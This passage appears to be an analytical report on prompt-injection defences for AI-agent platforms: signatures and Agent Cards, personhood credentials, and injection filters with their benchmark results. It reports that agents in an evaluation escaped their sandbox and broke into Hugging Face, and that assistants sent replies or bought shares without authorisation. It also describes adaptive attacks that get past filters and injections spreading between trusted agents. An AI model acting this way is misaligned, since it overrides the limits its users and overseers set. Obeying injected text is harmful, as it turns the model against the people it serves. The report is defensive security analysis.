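On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. The number of posts then grew so quickly that the share receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. All the posting examples in the 41 archived copies of its files used the general forum, which received 63.4% of all posts. Automated cryptocurrency spam also contributed to that share.

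When agents' behaviour changes after a new instruction, the instruction isn't always the cause. On 14 February Moltbook added a line telling agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general forum, and such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Posts on other subjects therefore fell by about 79% over the same period, so most of the drop had little to do with the new rule.

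An authenticated source is therefore only as safe as the people who control it, which since March has meant Meta. An agent that installs a copy of the files must also trust whoever uploaded it. The copy on ClawHub includes the good advice to refuse any request to send a Moltbook key elsewhere, but ClawHub's own scanner has flagged that copy as suspicious. A digital signature could show whether a copy matches the original, but not whether the original is safe.

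### One credential per person

John Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that a network cannot prevent such attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. Tests that consume computing power, such as Moltbook's puzzle, limit attackers only by how much computing they can afford. Requiring a passport from every owner is an alternative, but it would end anonymity and create a database that would do at least as much damage if exposed as the one Wiz found.

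*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit how many accounts each person can open without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives that person one credential. The person can then prove to any website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Neither the issuer nor the websites can use these proofs to follow the person from site to site, even if they cooperate.

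One common way to build this starts with a secret number *s* on the owner's phone, which the issuer has certified without learning it. To register an agent, the phone computes a pseudonym:

*pseudonym = H(s, name of the platform, i)*

*H* is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but cannot practically be run backwards. The number *i* runs from 1 to *k*, the most agents the platform allows each person. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the platform verify that the pseudonym was computed correctly from a certified secret without revealing anything else. An owner who tries to register more than *k* agents has to reuse a pseudonym, which the platform will detect. An owner's pseudonyms on different platforms do not match because the formula includes the platform's name.

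Under such a system, Nagli's million accounts would have required credentials from a million people if *k* were 1, or from 100,000 if it were 10. A ban would also be harder to evade, because opening a new X account would not be enough. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues a credential of this type to people whose irises it has scanned, and lets them delegate it to an agent.

Privacy is the first difficulty. The mathematics protects people when they use a credential, but the issuer still has to establish that each applicant is new, usually from identity documents or biometric data. If iris scans leak, people cannot change their irises. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023 and Spain did so in 2024 over its handling of personal data. Websites may also identify people by other means, such as their email or network address. If many sites began to demand a credential,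 people who wanted to speak anonymously would depend on the issuer's goodwill.

Any enrolment process will also exclude some people, such as those who lack documents or a suitable phone, or who live far from an enrolment centre. The system suits companies poorly too, because an airline may have good reason to run thousands of agents, and a platform can't use a per-person limit to judge how many are reasonable. Platforms would probably need a separate route for organisations, based on company registration or domain names, and attackers would then look for the cheaper route.

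Resale may be the hardest problem. Someone with no interest in Moltbook loses little by selling their place on it, and the privacy protections make the sale hard to detect. Press reports in 2023 described brokers selling World accounts verified with other people's irises. Issuers can make credentials expire or require a fresh scan of the holder's face, but each such measure adds to the burden on honest users and requires someone to collect more data. Even if credentials can be bought, requiring them would make a large Sybil attack more expensive than it is today, though it would do much less against an attacker who needs only one account and one well-placed post.

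If an agent can use its owner's credential without asking the owner, an attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection can use it too. The resulting posts will carry valid proof that a real person stands behind them.

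## Signed messages and Agent Cards: what a signature proves

After a platform checks an account, it still has to verify that each message comes from that account. Moltbook's API keys are a weak way to do this because an agent has to send its key with every request. A digital signature avoids this weakness because the sender creates it with a private key that never leaves their computer. The signature is attached to the message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

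### How signing works

Suppose an airline's agent tells a travel agency's agent that a passenger's flight has changed.

1. The airline has already generated a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. The airline's software puts the message *m* through a hash function, which reduces it to a short number, and combines that number with the private key: *signature = Sign(private key, m)*.
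3. The airline sends the message and the signature together.
4. The agency's software computes *Verify(public key, m, signature)*. The result is "valid" only if someone used the matching private key on exactly this message. If anyone has changed a single digit of the flight number, the check fails.

Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages, including messages the attacker chose, has no practical way to produce a valid signature for a new one. This protects only against forgery. It also depends on the airline keeping its private key secret and the agency having the airline's real public key, neither of which mathematics can ensure.

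A signature doesn't expire on its own. Someone who copies a signed confirmation can send it again later, and it will still pass the signature check. Designers therefore include the date, a serial number and the intended recipient in the text the sender signs.

### What an Agent Card holds

The A2A protocol uses signatures for one document, the Agent Card, which describes an agent to others. A client, the agent that wants to hand over work, reads the card before sending anything. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, every card must give the agent's name, description, version, abilities and skills, the kinds of data it accepts and returns, and at least one address for reaching it. The provider's name, the login methods and the signature are optional, so a card can be valid without identifying the agent's provider.

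*Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, warns that a forged card substituted for the real one could send a client's requests to the wrong server, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

Two copies of the same card may list the fields in a different order or use different spacing, and either difference would change the hash, so the airline first converts the card to a standard form. It leaves out the signature field and certain fields that hold only default values, sorts the rest and removes unnecessary spaces. It then signs the result and attaches the signature, with a header that identifies the algorithm and the key. The header may also include a web address where clients can fetch the public key.

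To check the card, a client obtains the key, converts the card to the standard form the signer used and verifies the signature against that form. If the signer's and client's programs leave out different fields, a genuine card will fail the check.

The weak point is how the client obtains the key. An impostor could write a card in the airline's name, sign it with their own key and give an address on their own server as the key's location in the header. A client that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid. The specification's steps for checking a card do not require the key's address to match the provider's, and in its sample card the two are on different domains. Clients can avoid this by keeping a store of keys they already trust, which the specification allows but does not require. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that signing protects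 a card's integrity but does not establish identity. The client must still decide whether to work with the organisation behind the key.

A client that fetches a card over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use, can already verify which domain it came from. A signature is most useful when the card arrives some other way, such as through a directory of agents, because the proof stays with the card. A2A has no standard directory, so each operator has to choose or build one.

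### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

The specification allows providers to sign their cards but doesn't require it, and it only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. An airline that signs its card gains little if its partners never check the signature. *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025), from the security company Semgrep, criticised optional signing in version 0.3. Semgrep expected forged cards to become a common attack because they are easy to make and no central registry exists to expose them. AG2's framework has separate settings for signing and checking, and developers have to switch on each one.

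| Matter | Rule in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in live systems | Required |
| Authenticating each request | Required, using the login methods on the card |
| Checking what each caller may do | Required, but the operator writes the rules |
| Signing the Agent Card | Optional |
| Verifying a card's signature | Recommended |
| Signing individual messages | No field for a signature |
| Sanitising content | Required for one data format, with no method given |
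| What an approval covers and how long it lasts | Left to the operator, the issuer or an extension |

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, lists the fields of an A2A message, and none of them holds a signature. The encrypted connection and the login show the agency's agent that it is dealing with the airline, but they don't give it proof that it can pass on. If it forwards the airline's message to a hotel's agent, the hotel can verify only that the message came from the agency.

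A2A's rule on sanitising is vague. The registration of the data format for its ordinary web version requires implementations to sanitise user-provided content "to prevent injection attacks". The rule does not mention language models, and a developer could reasonably take it to mean older attacks such as SQL injection.

Semgrep notes that A2A does not enforce short-lived login tokens, so a leaked token may work for a long time. It also notes that a token for making payments may not be limited to a single transaction.

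### Permission for a single task

Once the airline knows who is calling, it still has to decide what the caller may do. A2A leaves this to the airline, but version 1.0 lets an agent pause mid-task and ask for authorisation. An agent that receives the request but can't grant it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers. According to AGNTCY, the specification's working draft adds warnings that the pause itself grants nothing and that operators must not assume one approval extends to later messages on the same task.

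AGNTCY issues Agent Badges, signed credentials that contain an agent's card and link it to the organisation behind it. A stranger can verify a badge without prior arrangement, although AGNTCY points out that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. Administrators also list the tools an agent may use, and each rule allows a tool, forbids it or requires a person's approval. Software checks these rules every time the agent calls a tool, so a change can take effect at the next call.

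These permissions still belong to the agent, not the task. An agent allowed to search its owner's email can do so during any task, including one given by an attacker. AGNTCY wants permissions that apply to one task and expire with it, but three of the pieces needed for this do not exist yet.

The first is a way for a request to name the operation it wants. An A2A message states the operation only in free text, so the receiver has nothing definite to compare with its rules. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, since otherwise an attacker could declare extra powers. AGNTCY also needs a link between its approval system and A2A's pause, and an agreed format for the permission that comes back.

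*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a format for a closely related purpose: showing that a user has delegated authority to an agent. It uses three tokens, signed statements that a service can check. One identifies the user, another the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the user allows the agent to do. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already handle logins on much of the web. It would let the airline distinguish an agent that acts for a passenger from one that only claims to.

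Standards work is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several relevant drafts. The most useful for open platforms would let an agent's software identify itself to a login server by giving a web address that the agent's operator controls. The server would find the software's public key through that address. At present, someone often has to register each agent with each partner in advance and exchange a secret, which is impractical among strangers. Another draft describes tokens that carry a tamper-proof record of a chain of calls, but only within one organisation's systems. A third covers sharing authorisation information between organisations.

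Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft does not imply the IETF's approval. For example, *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) is an individual's proposal for letting agents reveal only selected parts of their cards, and it was due to expire in September. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In it, NIST proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents, and also asked for comments on prompt injection.

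### Why an authentic message can still be dangerous

Even if all these standards were complete and everyone used them, a signed message could still contain an attack. The argument has three premises:

1. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.
2. The holder of a key can write an injection and sign it.
3. An agent that holds a key can take in someone else's injection, repeat it in a message of its own and sign that.

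It follows that an injection can carry a valid signature, so a valid signature does not show that a message is safe.

The first premise describes what signatures do, and the second is hard to dispute where strangers can obtain keys. The third depends on how agents behave, and the AgentWorm attack, which spread along a chain of OpenClaw agents, supports it. Signing would not have stopped the attack from spreading if each agent's software had automatically signed whatever the model wrote.

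A signature may still be good evidence that a message is safe, even though it doesn't prove it, but the strength of that evidence depends on who can get a key. Among ten companies that have vetted each other, very few signed messages may be hostile, so a valid signature is a good reason to be less wary of a message. If Moltbook had given every account a signing key, attackers would have signed their posts too, and the share of hostile posts among the signed ones would have been the same as it was among all posts before.

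Three kinds of sender show where signatures help and where they don't.

An impostor without the airline's private key can't produce a valid signature in the airline's name. If the agency checks signatures and has the right public key, it will reject the impostor's message whatever it contains, so it doesn't need to detect an injection. The impostor's best remaining option is to register a similar name and sign with their own key, hoping nobody notices the difference.

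PECB Insights, a magazine for security professionals, describes a demonstration in which a malicious remote agent manipulated a financial assistant over several turns of conversation. In one scenario, the assistant revealed its configuration and earlier conversations with users. In another, it bought shares without the user's approval. The magazine attributes the attack's success to the malicious agent's ability to remember the exchange, adapt its messages and stay hidden from the user. An agent can do all of this under its real identity, so a signature would probably not have prevented the attack.

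A stranger can attack through its Agent Card before the first message. The card's descriptions and sample prompts may end up in the client's context window, and Ghumare cites a warning from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that they can contain injections. A card that contains an injection can still have a valid signature.

An attacker can hijack a trusted agent. In October 2026, several news outlets reported that injections could travel over links between agents that trust each other. Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that an agent may check a request from a trusted agent less strictly than one from outside.

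Syed (2026) describes "protocol pivoting", an attack that moves from one protocol to another, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the IETF in June. MCP is a common way of connecting agents to tools. In the attack, an injection in something an agent reads makes the agent use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name. Every message in this chain could come from the agent it appears to come from.

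Headlines overstate the published evidence for the full chain. Syed's draft describes the pattern and recommends further analysis, but its test results cover only flaws in individual servers built for testing. Antipov says that the researcher demonstrated such chains, and connects them with a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox that let an attacker make the server contact internal addresses. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it, but the fix closes only one entry point and doesn't address the trust between agents. AgentWorm remains the better evidence that injections pass from one agent to the next.

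A trusted agent can also cause harm without being hijacked. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for anything that would help them finish their task. Checking the agents' identities would not have helped, because their identities were genuine.

### Signing in a team of six agents

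Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much signing helps. They built a team of six agents to analyse companies' financial filings, with an orchestrator dividing the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They ran the team on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest success rate among the three.

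The attacker could control content that at least one agent read, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy devised 14 types of attack and wrote 50 versions of each, revising those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. Three types arrived through the user's input, four through the output of tools, and four through messages between agents. The other three were meant to turn a local compromise into a system-wide failure by manipulating the orchestrator.

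They then tested four defences. Agents signed their messages to each other, with a record of each message's provenance (its origin and the agents that had contributed to it), and set aside unsigned messages. A sanitiser checked the format and length of everything that entered or left an agent and searched it for instructions. Each agent could use only the tools its role required. A monitor compared the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

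| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless messages.

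The 2.8% is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say signing stops three of the four attacks between agents: instructions that a compromised agent puts in its output, text formatted to look like a system message, and requests that take work outside the intended chain. They do not say that it stops the fourth, in which an agent writes so much that the recipient's standing instructions drop out of its context window. This attack succeeded 28% of the time. If signing stopped the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the average would be 28% ÷ 4 = 7%, not 2.8%.

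Other figures are inconsistent too. Four attacks with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, so the rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 2.8% is not. Pooling the three models would give 600 attempts, which would make 2.8% possible but not the 4.6% for tool output with all four defences. The sanitiser limits message length specifically to stop the flooding attack, yet the rate between agents stayed at 31% with sanitisation alone.

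The overall result also seems to be wrong. Weighting the four rates in the bottom row by the number of attack types gives 3.2%, not 4.2%. The same calculation on the top row gives the reported 31.2%, so the 4.2% may be a slip. The higher figure makes the defences look slightly worse than the four rates do, but errors like these make it unwise to rely on any of the exact figures.

A larger problem is that Paul and Nandy's argument for signing, that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, doesn't cover the first of their message attacks. In that attack, the injection comes from a compromised member of the team, which has a key and doesn't need to forge anything. The provenance record might have helped if recipients had rejected messages that drew on suspect sources, but the paper mentions only setting aside unsigned messages. Perhaps the experimenters inserted the hostile messages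 into the channel themselves, without a key. If so, they tested whether signing stops impostors, which it should, but not whether it stops compromised agents.

The attacks through tool output are more informative. Signing left their success rate at 43%, and a poisoned document is one way an attacker can hijack a trusted agent.

### From a closed team to an open platform

Even if the figures were reliable, they would describe a closed team. One operator created all six agents and issued their keys, so an unsigned message could only be a mistake or an attack, and rejecting it did no harm. An open platform has to give keys to newcomers, some of whom will be attackers, so rejecting unsigned messages excludes only people who haven't registered.

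Provenance records would also be weaker. The operator of a closed team can program every agent to record its sources honestly. On an open platform, a hostile agent can sign a false account of where its text came from, and the signature will show only who provided that account. Monitoring is also harder on an open platform, because it depends on a description of who normally sends what to whom. This is easy to specify for a team of six, but a forum where any agent may answer any other has no fixed pattern to compare with.

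Paul and Nandy's limits on tools would carry over best, because an owner can restrict what her own agent may do without knowing anything about the strangers whose messages it reads or needing their cooperation. She would still have to decide which tools a general assistant needs, which is harder than choosing tools for a compliance agent with one job.

### What authentication is good for

Authentication is still useful because it stops attackers from impersonating other senders to exploit their reputations. It also limits the damage from a breach of the platform. If Moltbook had stored only public keys, someone who stole its database could not have signed new posts in other agents' names, and readers who checked signatures would have noticed any changes to old posts. An attacker could still steal a private key from its owner's computer.

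Signatures also make blocking and accountability possible. A travel agency that receives an injection with the airline's signature knows whom to call and which key to stop trusting. It can show the message to the airline or a court, and the airline can't easily deny having sent it. If a hijacked agent was responsible, signed records of each exchange would help investigators trace the injection to its source. Blocking and accountability work much better with an airline, which has a reputation to protect, than with an account that can be replaced for free.

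The most promising use of signatures is to verify real approvals. Suppose the airline changes a booking only when the passenger has signed the change, and her key is on her phone, where her agent can't use it. An injection might cause the agent to request a change, but it could not produce her signature. The airline would check that the signature covered the exact booking and new date.

AGNTCY's sketch of a similar permission lists the person who approved it, the chain of agents acting for that person, the task, the action and the expiry time. Nobody issues permissions in this form yet. When they do, the passenger will still need to understand what she is signing, and she may sign the wrong thing if the explanation on her phone comes from a hijacked agent.

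## Filtering messages for injected instructions

A filter screens the text of a message, whereas a signature identifies its sender. Filtering suits an open platform because strangers can still send messages without keys, fixed formats or prior agreement. But a filter has to distinguish harmful instructions from useful ones, often using only the text.

### Four ways to screen a message

Pattern rules, the simplest filters, search for phrases and formats common in known attacks. They use almost no compute, but an attacker can get past them by rewording the attack, and they also flag harmless posts that quote a known attack.

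A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of harmless and malicious text. It gives each message a score, and the filter flags messages that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate (the share of injections flagged), but it also raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless messages flagged). Meta's downloadable Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 models are classifiers of this kind.

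A third method uses a second language model as a judge. In the version Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the judge receives the user's request and one piece of retrieved text, then outputs whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The results depend heavily on how the developer words the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), four wordings gave catch rates from 11% to 93% on indirect injections, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. In some systems, the second model also rewrites the text to remove the suspected instructions.

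With marking, the developer leaves text from outside unchanged, puts special characters around it, and tells the receiving model to treat it as information rather than instructions. This is filtering only in a loose sense, since the model still reads the injection and must follow the developer's instruction about the marked text. Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest that models often fail to do so.

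The platform, the gateway or the receiving agent can screen messages. A platform can check each post once, before any agent reads it, which also protects owners who have taken no precautions. But it has no access to what each reader's owner has asked for, and its mistakes affect every reader. A filter in OpenClaw's gateway checks text as it arrives, at a threshold the owner chooses. A judge that works for the receiving agent can also take the owner's request into account, but thousands of agents may then each spend compute checking the same popular post.

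### Training the receiving model instead

Developers can also train the receiving model to read injected instructions without following them. The best-known open method is *SecAlign* (2024), which researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, revised in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025).

1. Take an ordinary exercise that consists of an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
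2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the history of yoga.
3. Prepare two responses, a desirable one that gives the recipe and an undesirable one that discusses yoga.
4. Adjust the model so that it favours the first response over the second.

For an input *x*, a desirable response *d* and an undesirable response *u*, the training minimises

*loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(d|x) / π₀(d|x) ) − log( π(u|x) / π₀(u|x) ) ] )*

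Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and *π₀* is the probability the original model gave it. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was before training and the answer about yoga becomes less likely.

The original SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning. Its developers tested this change on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs with planted injections. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign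 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the same model without the training.

The method requires developers to pass outside text to the model in a separate, labelled part of the input. It also assumes that this text never contains instructions the model should follow. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that summarises web pages, but much less so on Moltbook, where agents also look for instructions such as the podcast skill.

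### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested both kinds of defence on messages that do not look like attacks. They used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the recipient's assistant already has authority to reply, for example under a company policy. In the other, the clause makes an ordinary request or mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the typical vocabulary of an injection.

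They first tested whether Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 could tell the two versions apart, using AUROC. This is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on the filter's threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

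Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that a classifier cannot detect this kind of manipulation from the email alone, because the claim of authority is an attack only if the user never gave that authority. Their conclusion is convincing, but the test falls outside what Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to do. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, limits the filter to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's broader "injection" label as "too broad to be useful". On direct attempts to break a model's rules, Meta reports a catch rate of 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate. The score of 0.59 therefore shows a gap in what the filter covers more than a failure at its intended task. Flagging every claim of authority to close that gap would also block the true ones.

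In a second test, the researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version of it trained with SecAlign. Each model acted as an email assistant with a tool for sending messages. When the user asked only for a summary, the model was supposed to send no replies.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | With SecAlign training |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an unauthorised reply to an ordinary email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Sent an unauthorised reply to an email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
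| Flagged injections when asked to report them | 89.8% | 54.6% |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer two tentative explanations for the extra replies. The training may have suppressed only responses to familiar attack patterns, or it may have relied on the simplifying assumption that an assistant never acts on outside requests. That assumption would conflict with their system prompt, which allowed some actions.

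The false claim of authority explains little of the difference, since it added only three or four percentage points for either model. Most of the unauthorised replies would have been sent without it. The trained model may be more likely to use its tools. In its developers' tests, it completed 84.5% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original. The system prompt in the email test would have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to send messages directly when appropriate, without asking first.

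The third row of the table comes from 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public challenge and hid in ordinary emails. The user asked each model to summarise the emails and warn about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, so both resisted the injections, but the trained model reported far fewer of them. This would matter on a forum, where agents' warnings to each other are one of the few defences that need no central authority.

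The developers come closest to a reply in *Meta-SecAlign*, where Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues attribute the original method's loss of usefulness to the shortcut and to poor training responses, and call their own work an "initial step". *SecAlign* had already described its method as not being a standalone solution. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite *Meta-SecAlign* as the source of the model they tested, so fixing the shortcut apparently did not prevent the unauthorised replies. Their main account of the experiment does not specify whether the emails reached the model in the labelled part of the input that the training relies on. If they did not, the test was unfair to the defence.

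Other models recognise an injection and follow it anyway. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models the same web pages twice, once with a request to detect injections and once with an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the page but still followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. A separate check before the agent starts work may therefore catch attacks that the same model would otherwise follow.

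### What current filters catch

In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen filters and two judges on text returned by an agent's tools. For two simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service test τ-bench, he replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to guarantee that every result was harmless. He then planted known attacks and replayed the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The first column of figures in the table below shows false positives on harmless AgentDojo text at each filter's default threshold. The other columns show catch rates after Liu adjusted the threshold to allow 1% false positives on each benchmark.

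| Filter | False positives, default | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A filter's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its developers trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA examples. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When those 53 attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them 52.1% of the time, slightly less often than the nine it had never seen (55.8%). Filters seem to learn the kind of document an attack appears in as much as the attack itself. *Beyond Pattern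 Matching* (2026) similarly notes that developers who reported false positive rates below 1% for their classifiers had tested them on the same kind of data they used for training. None of Liu's benchmarks consists of posts by agents, so a forum operator would have to test a filter on the forum's own posts.

False alarms can also stop an agent's work entirely. At its default threshold, PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an injection with complete confidence. It flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo tool results. Because most tasks require several tool calls, these false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks.

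Filters given the user's request still made many errors. Two judges built on small models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers. Liu also passed the request to Sheltron, a small filter whose makers had never documented that use, and its false positive rate on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

The houseplant post's suggestion belongs to the hardest category of injection, harmless tasks unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of BIPIA's attacks of this type after its special preparation. The next best filter caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%.

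Much larger models make better judges, but they still raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites, where a browser agent encountered them between September 2025 and September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of any general-purpose model, but it wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 3.8% to 4.8%. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections and Opus 5.5 about 80%, as calculated from the published accuracy and the fact that half of the test pages contain an injection.

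Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on other pairs from the same collection. It beat every general-purpose model, with false positive rates of 1.35% to 7.4%. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. Since its training and test pages came from the same source, it may do worse on pages from other sources.

### Attackers who adapt

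All these catch rates are for fixed attacks. A determined attacker can see what a filter blocks and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against such adaptive attacks, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. PIGuard did best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, though Liu's results suggest that it also raises many false alarms. When outside text was marked, ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate was 2% for ready-made attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

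Rates like these can't be compared directly with success rates for single attempts, because the attacker can try many times on each task. The automated attacker in this study could also see the filter's score for every attempt. A forum that kept its filter private would show an attacker only whether each post appeared. But if the filter can be downloaded, an attacker can run it on their own computer and refine a message without anyone noticing.

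Newer models resist injections better, but adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, revised versions succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 78.8% to 95.4% against five other models. These agents had no separate filter. Against Sonnet 5, the rate was 7.9% when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file, rather than give a different answer.

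An attacker may not need to experiment on the target. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an automated attacker to revise emails for an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising the attack's success rate from 0.67% to 96.7% across 150 scenarios. Without further changes, the revised emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Zenity Labs prepared its Moltbook field test in a similar way.

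Weak tests can make a defence look better than it is. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a "firewall", a second model that knows the user's task and rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions. It cut attack success to 0% on AgentDojo and τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. They also examined the benchmarks and found flaws. Agent Security Bench forced hostile tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful injection. Without this flaw, attack success against an undefended agent dropped from 73.6% to 9.25%. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the agent needed, which made the task impossible whether or not the agent obeyed them.

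Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own firewall, moving to a stronger attack whenever a weaker one failed. The attacks' cumulative success rate on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks reached 30%, compared with 75.5% against PromptArmor, another defence that uses a second model. The firewall also reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 83.0% to 74.1%, while an older detector reduced it to 41.5%. On τ-bench, that detector stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 51.7% to 6.9%.

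Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The model card for the first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives the same reason for using one: less motivated attackers tend to use common phrases, and an attack that gets past the filter must still work on the model behind it. Moltbook has had many crude attacks. A filter that recognised the first of the 1,884 injection posts in the campaign of 31 January could probably have blocked most of the others.

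### What false alarms cost an open forum

Malicious posts are a small minority, so a filter with a low false positive rate can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. 10a Labs counted 3,378 malicious posts among 228,684. Paul and Nandy reported a false positive rate of 2.3% for the classifier in their six-agent team. If a filter with that rate is assumed to catch 90% of malicious posts, it would correctly flag about 3,040 posts and wrongly flag about 5,180 of the other 225,306.

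- Harmless posts flagged: 225,306 × 0.023 ≈ 5,180
- Malicious posts flagged: 3,378 × 0.90 ≈ 3,040
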